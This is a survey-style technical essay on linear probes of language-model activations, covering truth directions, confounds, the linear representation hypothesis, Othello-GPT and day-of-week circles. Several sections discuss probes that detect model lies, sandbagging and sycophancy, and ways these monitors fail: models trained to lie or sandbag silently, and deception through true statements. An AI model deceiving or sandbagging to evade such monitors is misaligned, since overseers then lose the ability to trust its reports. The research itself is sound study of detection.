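If the two vectors have the same length, the probe can't separate true from false negated statements. If t_P is longer, the probe scores false negated statements higher than true ones. For example, with t_G = (1, 0) and t_P = (0, 1.2), a true affirmative statement scores 1 + 1.44 = 2.44, but a true negated one scores 1 − 1.44 = −0.44.

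Bürger and colleagues estimated two directions, t_G and t_P, by least squares from statements on six topics, using layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B-Instruct. When they left out one topic and tested on it, t_G classified both affirmative and negated statements accurately, while t_P was accurate on affirmative statements but almost always wrong on negated ones. The same structure appeared in two other models and in the version of LLaMA3-8B without instruction training. True and false comparisons of numbers, such as "Fifty-one is smaller than sixty-two", separated only along t_G.

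They then built a classifier, TTPD, from t_G and a direction that separates affirmative from negated statements. They compared it with logistic regression and CCS, training all three on both kinds of statement.

| Test | TTPD | Logistic regression | CCS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New topics | 93.9% | 94.5% | 82.3% |
| Statements joined by "and" or "or" | 75.1% | 70.2% | 69.7% |
| The model's own lies and honest replies | 95% | 79% | 73% |

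Logistic regression did as well as TTPD on new topics, so including negated statements in the training data is enough to solve the original problem. Marks and Tegmark paired their training sets for the same reason. The two-direction account mainly helps with less familiar material, especially the model's own replies.

Those replies came from 26 role-playing scenarios, each with two versions, one with an incentive to lie and one without. In one scenario, the model plays an estate agent who is asked about pests in a house that either has termites or doesn't. Since only one version gives the model a reason to lie, a classifier could succeed by detecting the incentive rather than the lie. Bürger and colleagues report a further check that TTPD detects the lie itself. The test is also small, with 49 clear lies and 55 clearly honest replies.

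After they removed both directions from the activations, a new probe could still separate true from false statements about cities. They attribute this to other features that correlate with truth within a single topic, which is a good reason to train on several topics in equal proportions.

### Is the fault in the probe or the network?

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* that a probe may fail on negated statements because the network represents truth differently in affirmative and negated statements. Researchers usually conclude instead that the probe learned something other than truth. Bao and colleagues trained four types of probe on affirmative statements and tested them on the negated versions, using eight Llama models.

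The probes failed on all six topics in both versions of Llama-2-7B. They succeeded on four topics in Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, on five in Llama-3.1-70B, and on all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The type of probe made little difference in the more capable models. On one topic, probes on a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with random weights had AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the trained model, so the probes weren't computing the answers by themselves.

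"Success" here means only an AUROC above 0.5, which is better than chance. The results still suggest that a truth direction learned from affirmative statements transfers better in more capable models. Under Bürger's formula, this would happen if t_G were longer relative to t_P in those models, though Bao and colleagues didn't measure the two directions separately.

Context can also change the truth direction. Adarsh and colleagues compared truth directions with and without a relevant document, and found a larger angle between them when the document contradicted what the model had learned in training than when it agreed. For some datasets, including the contradictory one, the angle grew again in the later layers of three of the four models. A probe trained on statements without context may therefore be least reliable when the context contradicts what the model learned in training.

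This measurement may also be confounded. Adarsh and colleagues got a true and a false completion of each statement by instructing the model to support it in one prompt and refute it in another, so the difference between the two activations also reflects the change of instruction. Because they computed the angle for each statement before averaging, the effect of the instruction doesn't cancel, and it could make the two directions look more or less alike than the truth representations are.

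### Setting truth against its rivals

A more direct test is to choose a suspected confound and build a dataset in which relying on it gives the wrong answer. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin, Bürger and colleagues, 2026) does this for three properties that often accompany truth in training data.

- Likelihood: the prompt contains questions with wrong answers and a scoring rule that rewards them, so the model gives the next wrong answer a higher probability than the right one.
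- Persona belief: the prompt tells the model to play a character with a false belief, such as "Nora believes 7 × 6 = 13", but doesn't tell it to express that belief.
- Compliance: the prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The right answer, "(13)", ignores the instruction, and the wrong answer, "[11]", follows it.

Eight earlier probes for truth, lying or deception each failed at least one of the three tests. All eight were linear and differed mainly in their training data.

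The team had built these tests to explain failures in a more natural setting. In that setting, three models gave 8,916 responses to factual questions, some as a helpful assistant and others as one of 15 characters whose beliefs contradict the facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. At first, the system prompt (the opening instructions that set the model's role) perfectly predicted whether a response was true. To remove this clue, the researchers placed both true and false responses after the same character's prompt. Many of the probes then failed to distinguish true responses from false ones.

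This counts as failure only if a probe is meant to track the assistant's beliefs. Von Klinski and colleagues define a lie as a statement that contradicts what the model consistently says as a helpful assistant, even if the character would believe it. They chose this definition for safety reasons, since a user can be misled either way. A probe that tracks the character's beliefs would still track something real, as the CCS probes did in the "Alice" experiment.

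The researchers also trained a new linear probe on elementary facts and answers that conflict with the instructions. It passed all three tests and separated true from false responses better than any earlier probe. The information was therefore linearly decodable, and better training data was enough for a probe to find it. But tests like these can rule out only the alternative explanations that someone has thought of. Elementary facts are also commonly believed, so the new probe's success doesn't settle Levinstein and Herrmann's original question.

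### When each label has its own source

Many datasets combine material from several sources, and sometimes each source supplies only one label. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, examined an extreme case. They trained probes on Qwen3-14B to tell apart three types of reasoning, using 250 problems for each:

- deduction, from a benchmark of logic puzzles with four possible answers
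- induction, from a benchmark of science questions with four possible answers
- abduction (choosing the best explanation), from a benchmark with two possible answers

At layer 32 of 40, the probe was 100% accurate. A probe that detected only which benchmark each example came from would get the same score, because the benchmark labels and the reasoning-type labels are identical. The score therefore doesn't by itself show that the model represents the three types of reasoning differently.

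Sahoo and colleagues tried to remove the effect of format. They used linear regression to predict each activation from the benchmark it came from, the number of possible answers and the length of the model's response. They then subtracted the prediction and trained a new probe on what remained. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, close to the 33.3% that guessing would give. They concluded that the original separation was due entirely to format.

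The fall to chance doesn't support that conclusion, because a network with a perfect representation of reasoning types would have given the same result. In this dataset, the benchmark determines the type of reasoning, so subtracting everything the benchmark predicts removes nearly all the difference between the class means, whatever caused it. By Belrose and colleagues' theorem on equal class means, that leaves a linear probe with almost nothing to find.

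Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that their method may remove real information along with format. They leave a milder version, which doesn't use the benchmark as a predictor, for future work. When they used only the two benchmarks with four possible answers, the probe was still almost perfect, so it didn't depend on the number of answers alone. Vocabulary, subject matter, style and the type of reasoning itself remain possible explanations.

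The study shows that the 100% score is not evidence that the model represents reasoning types separately. No adjustment after the fact can separate two labels that always occur together. A researcher would need problems of all three types in the same format and on the same subjects, or at least several benchmarks for each type, so that a probe could be trained on some benchmarks and tested on others.

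### Removing the words that give the answer away

The most obvious confound in text is wording. The text-only classifiers described earlier show how much of a probe's score word counts could explain, but not what the probe uses, since the probe and the classifier might succeed for different reasons. A low text-only score doesn't rule out wording either, because word counts leave out clues such as word order.

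Removing the telltale words tests whether a probe depends on them. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* (2026) did this for probes of sandbagging (deliberately doing worse than one can), sycophancy and bias. Filtering out the textual evidence, including system prompts and the model's written reasoning, lowered the probes' AUROC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting.

The study also trained models to show a behaviour without mentioning it in their outputs. On these models, the AUROC was 0.58 for bias, compared with 0.74 in the unfiltered tests, and 0.51 for sandbagging, compared with 0.89. A probe that seemed to detect sandbagging well was barely better than guessing when the model didn't mention the behaviour. However, these models had also been trained differently, so they might represent the behaviour in a way the probe hadn't learned to detect.

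*The Illusion of Intent* reports an even larger drop for probes that detect malicious requests. When the study removed the most predictive words, AUROC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 in several models. Probes with no useful information would score about 0.5, but these ranked harmless prompts above malicious ones more than 90% of the time. The altered prompts must still have differed in some systematic way that the probes associated with the wrong class. This shows that the probes depended heavily on wording, but it doesn't rule out that the activations contained information about intent.

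The same study uses matched prompts, in which harmless and malicious requests share their vocabulary but differ in intent. Matching keeps the text natural, while deleting words may make it unnatural. XSTest, the collection of safe and unsafe prompts that Tsatsos used, follows the same idea. However, matching controls only for what the researcher has matched. Two requests that share the word "kill" can still differ in length, or in whether they mention a person.

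### Where a probe should fail

If a probe tracks one property, it should work wherever that property varies and fail where only something related to it varies. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* tests both predictions. Its mass-mean probes classify sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical, and its main test material is BLiMP, a collection of 67 datasets that each cover one kind of grammatical contrast.

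The study trained probes on example sentences from linguistics papers and a textbook, then tested them on all 67 datasets. It counted a probe as successful on a dataset if its accuracy was significantly higher than that of a probe trained on shuffled labels, and by at least five percentage points. The share of datasets on which probes succeeded ranged from 13.4% for the smallest model, with 14 million parameters, to 94.0% for Qwen3-14B.

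For 40 of the datasets, the word at which a sentence becomes ungrammatical is known. In "These dogs likes to jump", it is "likes". Probes could detect the error at that word and at the end of the sentence, but not at the word just before the error, where both versions could still continue grammatically. This rules out clues earlier in the sentence as the explanation for the probes' success.

Ungrammatical sentences are usually less probable than grammatical ones. To separate grammaticality from probability, the study trained probes on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. A probe that relied on probability should then do badly, but average accuracy fell by no more than 3.19 percentage points for any of the 25 models.

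The study then used 26 datasets as negative controls, with sentences that differ in related properties such as plausibility, factual truth, and how easily people can picture them. Probes trained on one grammatical contrast succeeded on another about 56% of the time, but on the related properties only about 11% of the time. Probes trained on the related properties succeeded on grammatical contrasts at about the same 11% rate.

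The 11% does reflect some overlap between the grammar direction and other features that make a sentence sound acceptable. To see whether this overlap mattered, the study removed the part of each grammar direction that lay along the average direction for the 26 related datasets. The probes worked almost as well as before. When the study instead removed the part along the average of 26 other grammar directions, the probes could no longer distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences.

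Together, these results make a strong case that the probes track something specific to grammar. But even in the five models with the best results, successful probes averaged only 66.6% accuracy on English, so the results don't show that the signal is strong. The negative controls also cover only the related properties that have datasets, so a feature other than grammaticality that all grammatical errors share could still explain the transfer.

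### What a confound means for a detector

A confound that undermines a claim about the network may not matter to someone who only wants a detector. If malicious requests nearly always contain certain words, a probe that responds to those words will catch most of them. But the correlation may not hold once the probe is in use. Attackers can rephrase their requests to avoid those words, and a probe that responds to written signs of deception will miss a model that deceives without leaving any.

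A lie detector can also miss deception because it tracks whether statements are true, and true statements can mislead. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) shows that some language models can reliably deceive without saying anything false. For example, a seller who knows a house has termites might answer a question about pests by saying that the last inspection found none. If that is true, a perfect truth probe would classify the answer as true even though it misleads the buyer.

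Other researchers train probes on deceptive behaviour more broadly, as Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues did in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). According to von Klinski and colleagues, a later evaluation by Kretschmar and colleagues found that these probes can fail to generalise. A broader target also has more related features that a probe might track instead, such as an instruction to deceive or a dishonest character.

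*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) compares four kinds of lie detector, including two activation probes. Across 31 models that had been prompted to lie, ranging from 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, all four tended to work better on more capable models. On 13 models that had learned to lie through training, both probes did much worse, as did a detector based on the probabilities of the model's words. Prompts that give a model a reason to lie may supply clues that are missing when the lying comes from training, though the training could also have changed how the models represent what they say.

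Only a detector that reads the model's written reasoning still performed well, with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on lies and honest answers) of 0.82. The comparison partly favours this detector, because the researchers had used the same written reasoning to check that the models believed the opposite of what they said. But without some check of this kind, a detector's score is hard to interpret, because a probe that doesn't flag an answer as a lie hasn't made a mistake if the model doesn't believe the answer is false. Cooney and colleagues found that many earlier models trained to lie didn't hold the beliefs that researchers had assumed.

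## Does being readable by a linear probe mean being linearly represented?

A weighted sum of activations can predict a property even if the network stores it in pieces or in some shape other than a direction. Researchers often conclude from a probe's success that the network stores the property along a direction, but that conclusion needs more evidence, even when the probe is accurate on new examples, couldn't have learned the task by itself, and tracks the property rather than a confound.

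The linear representation hypothesis holds that networks store properties as directions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted 16 papers that had used the phrase by the end of 2023 and 612 by December 2025. Many of these papers assume the hypothesis, without testing it, to justify a method such as linear probing. The survey separates a strong version, in which networks store all features of their input as directions, from a weak one, in which they store only some that way. A single counterexample refutes the strong version, but almost nothing can refute the weak one, because its defenders can always reply that the feature in the counterexample isn't one of those stored as directions.

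Both versions leave open what "as a direction" means. It can mean at least four things:

- A hyperplane separates the classes, which is what a probe's accuracy measures.
- A direction carries the property in degrees, so that an activation farther along it has more of the property.
- Properties add up as vectors. The activation is a sum b + x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …, where each W is the direction of one property and each x is its amount.
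- Shifting an activation along the direction changes the property as the network treats it.

A linear probe can read a property that the model doesn't represent linearly. If cold, warm and hot water sit at 0, 3 and 2 along some direction, a threshold of 1 separates cold from the rest perfectly, even though warm water lies farther along than hot. Vector arithmetic can also work for some words and fail for others. In the best-known example, the word embedding for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". Lee, Canby and colleagues report that one set of embeddings solved 75% of such analogies on one test and fewer than 30% on a larger one.

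### Measuring a concept and changing it

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) works out how measuring a concept relates to changing it at the last layer of a language model. At that layer, the model has an activation λ for the text so far and a vector γ for each word in its vocabulary, and the probability of a word is proportional to e^(λ·γ). A concept is a difference between paired words, such as male versus female in "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman". It has a direction γ_W if the difference between the two word vectors points the same way in every pair.

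If it does, a linear probe can measure the concept. In the ratio of two probabilities, the normalising constant cancels, which leaves

log [P(queen) / P(king)] = λ·(γ(queen) − γ(king)) = α λ·γ_W

where α is a positive number that depends on the pair. The log-odds are a weighted sum of the activation's entries, and the weights have the same direction for every pair.

However, adding γ_W to the activation can change other concepts as well as the target. Suppose the measuring direction is (1, 0) for male to female and (1, 1) for lower case to capitals. Adding (1, 0) to the activation raises the log-odds of "queen" over "king" by 1, but it also raises those of "King" over "king" by 1. Adding (1, −1) instead raises the log-odds of "queen" over "king" by 1 without changing those of "King" over "king". Park and colleagues prove that, in general, a vector that changes only the target concept must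 be perpendicular to the measuring direction of every concept that can vary independently of the target. The best directions for reading and writing truth, discussed earlier, differ in the same way.

The two directions coincide under a different inner product, which is a rule for computing lengths and angles. Park and colleagues choose one that makes freely varying concepts perpendicular, and estimate it from the covariance of the word vectors:

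⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ b

The vector for changing a concept is then Cov(γ)⁻¹γ_W. In the example, if words vary equally and independently in gender and capitalisation, the covariance has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 1). Its inverse has the rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2), and multiplying it by (1, 0) gives (1, −1).

Training doesn't determine an inner product, because stretching the activations and shrinking the word vectors to match changes the angles but leaves every prediction the same. Suppose a researcher uses (1, 1) both as a steering vector and as the weights of a probe. If someone rewrites the model to double the first entry of every activation, the same steering step becomes (2, 1), but the probe needs the weights (½, 1) to give the same scores. Probe weights and steering vectors are therefore different kinds of object, and only a choice of inner product connects them. In *The Linear Representation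 Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) conclude from this that the hypothesis is a family of claims, and that evidence for one may not support another.

Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts in the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2. For 26 of them, the differences within word pairs lined up far better than the differences between random words, the exception being the relation between a thing and its parts. The French-to-Spanish direction they built from single-word translations also separated French from Spanish Wikipedia passages. Adding the male-to-female vector after "Long live the" changed the most probable next word from "king" to "queen".

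Their evidence that freely varying concepts are perpendicular is weaker. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a LessWrong post, argues that such right angles occur practically everywhere, even where they shouldn't. Lee, Canby and colleagues add that random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular anyway. The theorems also apply only to the last layer, which is followed by just a weighted sum and a softmax. Most probes read earlier layers, whose activations still pass through nonlinear steps.

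### The steps from accuracy to representation

Written out, the usual inference has four steps:

1. A linear probe predicts the property on new examples.
2. It succeeds because the activations contain one feature that is the property.
3. The network writes that feature along the probe's direction.
4. Moving an activation along that direction changes the property as the network treats it.

Held-out accuracy supports only the first step, and the inference can still fail at the second. Suppose a network that reads film reviews stores three features, each 1 or 0, for whether a review praises the acting, the plot and the music. People label a review positive if it praises at least two of the three. A probe with weights (1, 1, 1) and a bias of −1.5 labels all eight combinations correctly, while any one feature alone gets only 75% of them right. The probe adds up the praise and compares the total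 with a threshold. Nothing in the network does this, so the network has no feature for a positive review.

The later steps fail here too. No single vector stands for "positive", because the shift that makes a review positive depends on what the review already praises. If it praises only the acting, adding praise for the plot, a shift of (0, 1, 0), makes it positive. If it praises only the plot, it needs a shift of (1, 0, 0) or (0, 0, 1) instead. A researcher who moves (1, 0, 0) along the probe's direction by adding (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) gets (1.5, 0.5, 0.5). The probe scores this as clearly positive, but it would mean praising the acting one and a half times and the plot and the music half a time each, which no review can do. Nobody can predict from the probe's accuracy how the later layers would process this vector.

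Even when a single feature exists, a probe's direction can differ from the one the network writes it along, as in the earlier two-entry example with truth. Even if the two directions agree, later layers may not use the feature, or may respond to it only within a narrow range, so the fourth step needs an intervention.

### What a linear probe can miss

A probe can also score badly even though the property is present in a form that the next layer could easily use, so low accuracy does not show that the property is absent.

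One such form is the exclusive-or of two features. Suppose an activation has two entries that are each 1 or −1, equally often and independently, and the answer is yes when they differ. The yes cases are (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and the no cases are (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Both classes have the mean (0, 0), so by the theorem of Belrose and colleagues on equal class means, logistic regression can do no better than output 50% for everything. Even the best possible straight line gets only three of the four cases right. But a layer with two ReLU units can compute

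ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a)

which is 2 when the entries differ and 0 when they match.

An activation's length can also encode a property. Suppose "yes" activations have length 2, "no" activations have length 1, and both point in every direction equally often. The class means are again equal, and a linear probe finds nothing, although the squared length separates the classes perfectly. If all the activations pointed the same way, a linear probe could read their length. Lee, Canby and colleagues include among their counterexamples a study by Csordás and colleagues, in which small recurrent networks stored a token's position in nested shells, like the layers of an onion.

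### The Othello board

An instructive failure of a linear probe came from a model that plays the board game Othello. Two players, one black and one white, take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from 20 million random Othello games. The model had to predict a legal next move, but it never saw a board or the rules. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Another version was trained without the games that began with a particular one of the four possible first moves, and its error rate was still only 0.02%, so the model hadn't just memorised games.

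Li and colleagues trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20% of squares at every layer, not much better than the error of about 27% on a network with random weights. A probe with one hidden layer had an error of only 1.7%, while the same probe on the random network stayed above 25%. They also edited the activations until the nonlinear probe's output was a different board, and the model's predicted moves changed to fit the new board. They concluded that the model had a nonlinear representation of the board.

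A year later, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg reached a different conclusion about the same model by changing the labels (*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, 2023). Their probes predicted whether the disc on a square belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("theirs").

| Method | Labels | Best accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Most common state of each square at that point in a game | black, white, empty | 61.8% |
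| Linear probe | black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear probe | black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear probe | mine, theirs, empty | 99.6% |

The two sets of labels differ by an exclusive-or. A disc's colour depends on both whether it is "mine" and whose turn it is, and the turn alternates with every move. Combining the two takes a hidden layer, which a linear probe lacks. The 75% is close to what a probe would get by recognising every empty square and guessing the colour of the rest, since about half the squares are empty on average over a game.

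In hindsight, "mine" and "theirs" are more useful categories for predicting moves, because the same rule then works for both players. Nanda and colleagues also found that some attention heads attend only to the player's own earlier moves and others only to the opponent's.

They tested the directions by adding the "mine" direction for a square to the activations at every layer, to turn the opponent's disc there into the player's own. They then compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 2.72 errors without the edit and 0.10 with it, slightly below the 0.12 from Li and colleagues' more complicated edits. For removing a disc, the averages were 2.73 without an edit and 0.02 with one.

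The original linear probes correctly showed that black and white were not linearly decodable, but they did not show that the model represented the board nonlinearly. The result depended on the data as much as on the labels. If Li and colleagues had used only positions with black to move, "black" and "mine" would have been the same label, and a linear probe would have done very well.

Nanda and colleagues warn against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a model. They imagine a network that computes gravity, which depends on the square of the distance between two objects. If the network stores the squared distance, someone could call that a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance, a more natural quantity.

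This freedom also makes the hypothesis too easy to defend, because a researcher whose linear probe fails can keep changing the label until one succeeds. Lee, Canby and colleagues therefore propose that every claim should specify the model, the layer, the property, the data and how much error is allowed. It should also specify whether it concerns decoding the property or the network's use of it. For Othello, the interventions were good evidence beyond the accuracy score. Their success alone doesn't favour one set of labels, because edits through the nonlinear probe had also worked, but with "mine" and "theirs" a single fixed vector per square was enough to make the edit.

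### Structure shared between directions

The linear probes for Othello have a separate direction for each of the 192 combinations of a square and a state. Nothing in them reflects that some squares are neighbours, or that "mine" means the same thing on every square. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, built this structure into the probe. Their probe learns one vector r for each square and one vector f for each of the three states. It also learns a linear map that turns the activation h into a table of numbers B(h), and its score for a square s and a state c is

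rₛᵀ B(h) f_c

A tensor product combines two vectors by multiplying every entry of one by every entry of the other. If the model represents the board as a sum of such products, one per square, we can recover what is on each square from that sum.

The probe reached 99% accuracy with 56,582 weights, compared with 98,304 for the linear probes. Much of that reduction is unrelated to the board, because a softmax over three scores depends only on their differences. An equivalent linear probe therefore needs only two directions per square, or 65,536 weights, and the probe has about 14% fewer than that.

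The geometry of the learned vectors is better evidence of shared structure. Lee and colleagues found that about 60% of the nearest neighbours of a square's vector belonged to squares that touch that square on the board. Row and column distances between squares explained 54% of the variance in how similar their vectors were. This figure fell to 24% when the researchers replaced the model's activations with a random code for the same boards, so the game positions and the probe's design explain only part of the layout.

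For any one square and state, the score is still a weighted sum of the activation's entries. The new probe is therefore a linear probe with restricted weights, and Lee and colleagues could recover from it directions very similar to those of the ordinary probes. The board is still linearly decodable, but their result suggests that the 192 directions may be by-products of a smaller set of parts. They don't claim that Othello-GPT itself computes tensor products.

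### Why do linear readouts work so often?

Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, use tensor products to explain the success of linear probes in general. If a network represents a sequence by just adding up one vector for each number, then 2, 1, 7 and 2, 7, 1 have the same representation. Taking the tensor product of each number's vector with a vector for its position before adding solves this.

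Suppose the first position has the vector (1, 0) and the second has (1, 1). The sequence 2, 7 becomes 2(1, 0) + 7(1, 1) = (9, 7), and the sequence 7, 2 becomes (9, 2). A probe with weights (1, −1) recovers the first number from either result, since 9 − 7 = 2 and 9 − 2 = 7. A probe with weights (0, 1) recovers the second. As long as no position's vector is a weighted sum of the others, a separate linear probe can read the number at each position exactly.

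Zhang and McCoy fitted a formula of this kind to the activations of several models for sentences such as "the actor will see the chef". They then calculated the weights of linear probes from the formula instead of training them, and these probes did about as well as trained ones. The formula explained more than 90% of the variance in three sentence-embedding models and at least 60% in three large language models. Unlike ordinary text, the sentences all had the same grammatical form, so the researchers knew in advance which positions to look for.

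In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue instead from the design of transformers. Attention modules move information between tokens through linear maps, and the final layer uses another linear map to compute word scores. Their theorem is that any feature the model communicates through such a map must lie in a fixed subspace, whatever the context. The proof is that if the map computes the feature as w·h, where h is the activation, then two activations that give the same value can differ only in directions perpendicular to w, so all the relevant information lies along w.

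The theorem assumes most of what it is meant to explain, because its definition of a communicable feature already requires that a linear map can decode the feature. It doesn't show that the features a network needs must be communicable in this sense. Transformers also contain MLPs, which can combine features nonlinearly, as in the exclusive-or example.

Saurez and colleagues trained a small transformer on division modulo 97, replacing its linear output layer with a nonlinear one. The network got about 95% of new problems right, but a linear probe reading the same activations as the output layer got only about 20%. In some runs the network arranged the numbers in circles, and in those runs the linear probe also succeeded. These results support their view that a linear output layer pushes the activations just before it into a linearly readable form, and that without such a layer the activations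 need not be linearly readable.

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) offers another explanation, based on the next-token prediction objective and the kind of solution that gradient descent tends to find. Like Park and colleagues' theorems, it covers only the last layer, but probes on language models often do best in the middle layers. Lee, Canby and colleagues list this mismatch as an open problem.

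Architecture and training objective also can't fully explain linearity, because both are the same for every property in a model, while only some properties are linear. The survey describes work by Merullo and colleagues in which a linear map could take countries to their capitals but not companies to their chief executives. Linear maps worked for the relations whose pairs often appear together in the training text. This is a correlation, but it suggests that linearity depends partly on the data.

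### Days of the week on a circle

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found features that need more than one direction. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the activations for the days of the week and for the months each lie around a circle in calendar order. Engels and colleagues call a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift can split it into parts that vary independently or parts that never occur together. Latitude and longitude might split into two independent features, for example, but the two coordinates of a point on a circle can't, because the value of one restricts the value of the other.

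They tested whether models use the circles with questions such as what day comes two days after Monday. Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. (GPT-2 has the circles too, but got only 8.) The researchers trained a probe to map the activation for the day onto

(cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7))

where k numbers the days from 0 to 6. They then replaced this point with the point for another day and set the rest of the activation to its average. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation did. When they moved the point to other places in the plane, Mistral's answer depended mainly on the angle.

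A linear probe for "Monday" would not reveal that a model represents the days of the week as evenly spaced points on a circle. If Monday is at (1, 0), the first entry is 1 for Monday and at most 0.62 for any other day, so a threshold of 0.7 picks out Monday every time. If a researcher tries to turn Thursday, at (−0.90, 0.43), into Monday by adding 1.65 to the first entry, the result is (0.75, 0.43), which the probe classifies as Monday. But its angle is 30 degrees, closer to Tuesday's 51 than to Monday's 0. If the model uses the angle to identify the day, it will treat the result as Tuesday.

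Whether the circle counts against the linear representation hypothesis depends on which version of the hypothesis is meant. The paper's original title, *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*, started a debate about what "linear" means. Engels and colleagues now agree that the circles are linear in the sense that each lies in a flat plane that a linear map can find, but not in the sense that a single direction represents the day of the week. Yao and colleagues also treat a feature that lies in a plane as compatible with linearity. Lee, Canby and colleagues, however, count the circles as nonlinear, along with the spirals that other researchers have found in representations of numbers.

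It is also doubtful that the angle around the circle represents time continuously. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" lies slightly toward Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly toward Tuesday, which suggested that it does. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this in Llama-3.1-8B with clock times such as "It was 9 pm on Monday". The time of day shifted the activation by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

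They also moved the activation partway toward the next day in prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". The hour the model predicted barely changed. A shift of the same size along the difference between late and early times, a direction off the circle, changed the predicted hour by one to two hours. When Gupta and colleagues steered the activation all the way around the circle from an early layer, the model's output changed little near each day and rapidly in between, as if there were seven separate states. In ordinary web text, the activations also clustered near the seven days, with almost none in between.

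A linear probe trained only on clearly true and clearly false statements can give a statement an intermediate score, but its accuracy gives no reason to think that the network represents a point halfway along the probe's direction as half true.

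## Does the network use what the probe reads?

A network can carry information that has no influence on its output. Suppose an activation has two entries, and the remaining layers compute the output from the first one alone. A linear probe can read the second entry perfectly, but changing that entry will never change the output. In a real network, such unused information may come straight from the input, because training puts little pressure on the network to remove it if it does no harm. It may also remain in the residual stream after an earlier layer has used it.

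A probe's accuracy can't show whether the network uses a property, because calculating that accuracy doesn't involve the network's output. Two studies from 2020 clearly demonstrated this problem.

### Properties the training task didn't need

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) asked whether probes find only the properties that a network needs for its task. They trained small networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They made verb tense useless for this task by keeping only pairs whose main verbs were both in the past tense, which left 69,652 training pairs. For comparison, they trained the same networks on an equally large sample of ordinary pairs. They repeated the experiment with only singular subjects, and again with only singular objects.

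Finally, they trained probes to predict each property from the networks' sentence vectors. The probes had a hidden layer, so they weren't linear. Words that signalled the property never appeared in both the training and test sentences, so memorising them couldn't help. These are the accuracies for one of the four network designs, where guessing would give 50%:

| Property | Trained on ordinary pairs | Trained with the property held constant |
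| --- | --- | --- |
| Tense of the main verb | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Subject singular or plural | 79.5% | 78.8% |
| Object singular or plural | 76.1% | 75.5% |

Across all four designs, holding a property constant never lowered the probe's accuracy by more than 2.6 points. Much of the information came from the word embeddings, which the networks had taken from an earlier model. When the networks in this design started from random embeddings and were trained on the full dataset, the probe's accuracy on tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. Even with random embeddings, holding tense constant made almost no difference to the probe's accuracy.

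In an artificial version of the task, the network only had to check whether two strings began with the same letter. Ravichander and colleagues inserted the letter "c" later in a random half of the strings. The "c" was irrelevant to the answer, yet a probe could detect it well above chance. Networks with smaller activations retained less information about the "c" and did the task equally well.

These experiments show that a probe can score the same whether or not training rewards a network for using a property. They don't show that the networks ignored tense, because nobody changed the tense information inside a network to see whether its answer changed.

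### Removing a property from BERT

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed a property from BERT's last-layer activations and measured how well BERT could still predict words.

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the activations.
2. Project the activations so that they no longer vary along the directions the classifier reads.
3. Train a new classifier on what remains and remove its directions too. Continue until a classifier scores no more than one point above the majority-class baseline.
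4. Pass the altered activations to BERT's word-prediction layer and compare its accuracy with the original.

Removing any direction can do damage, so the control was to remove the same number of random directions. BERT's word accuracy before any removal was high, about 94%, because the word to predict was visible in the input.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Majority class | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
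| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Type of grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, detailed | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, broad | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

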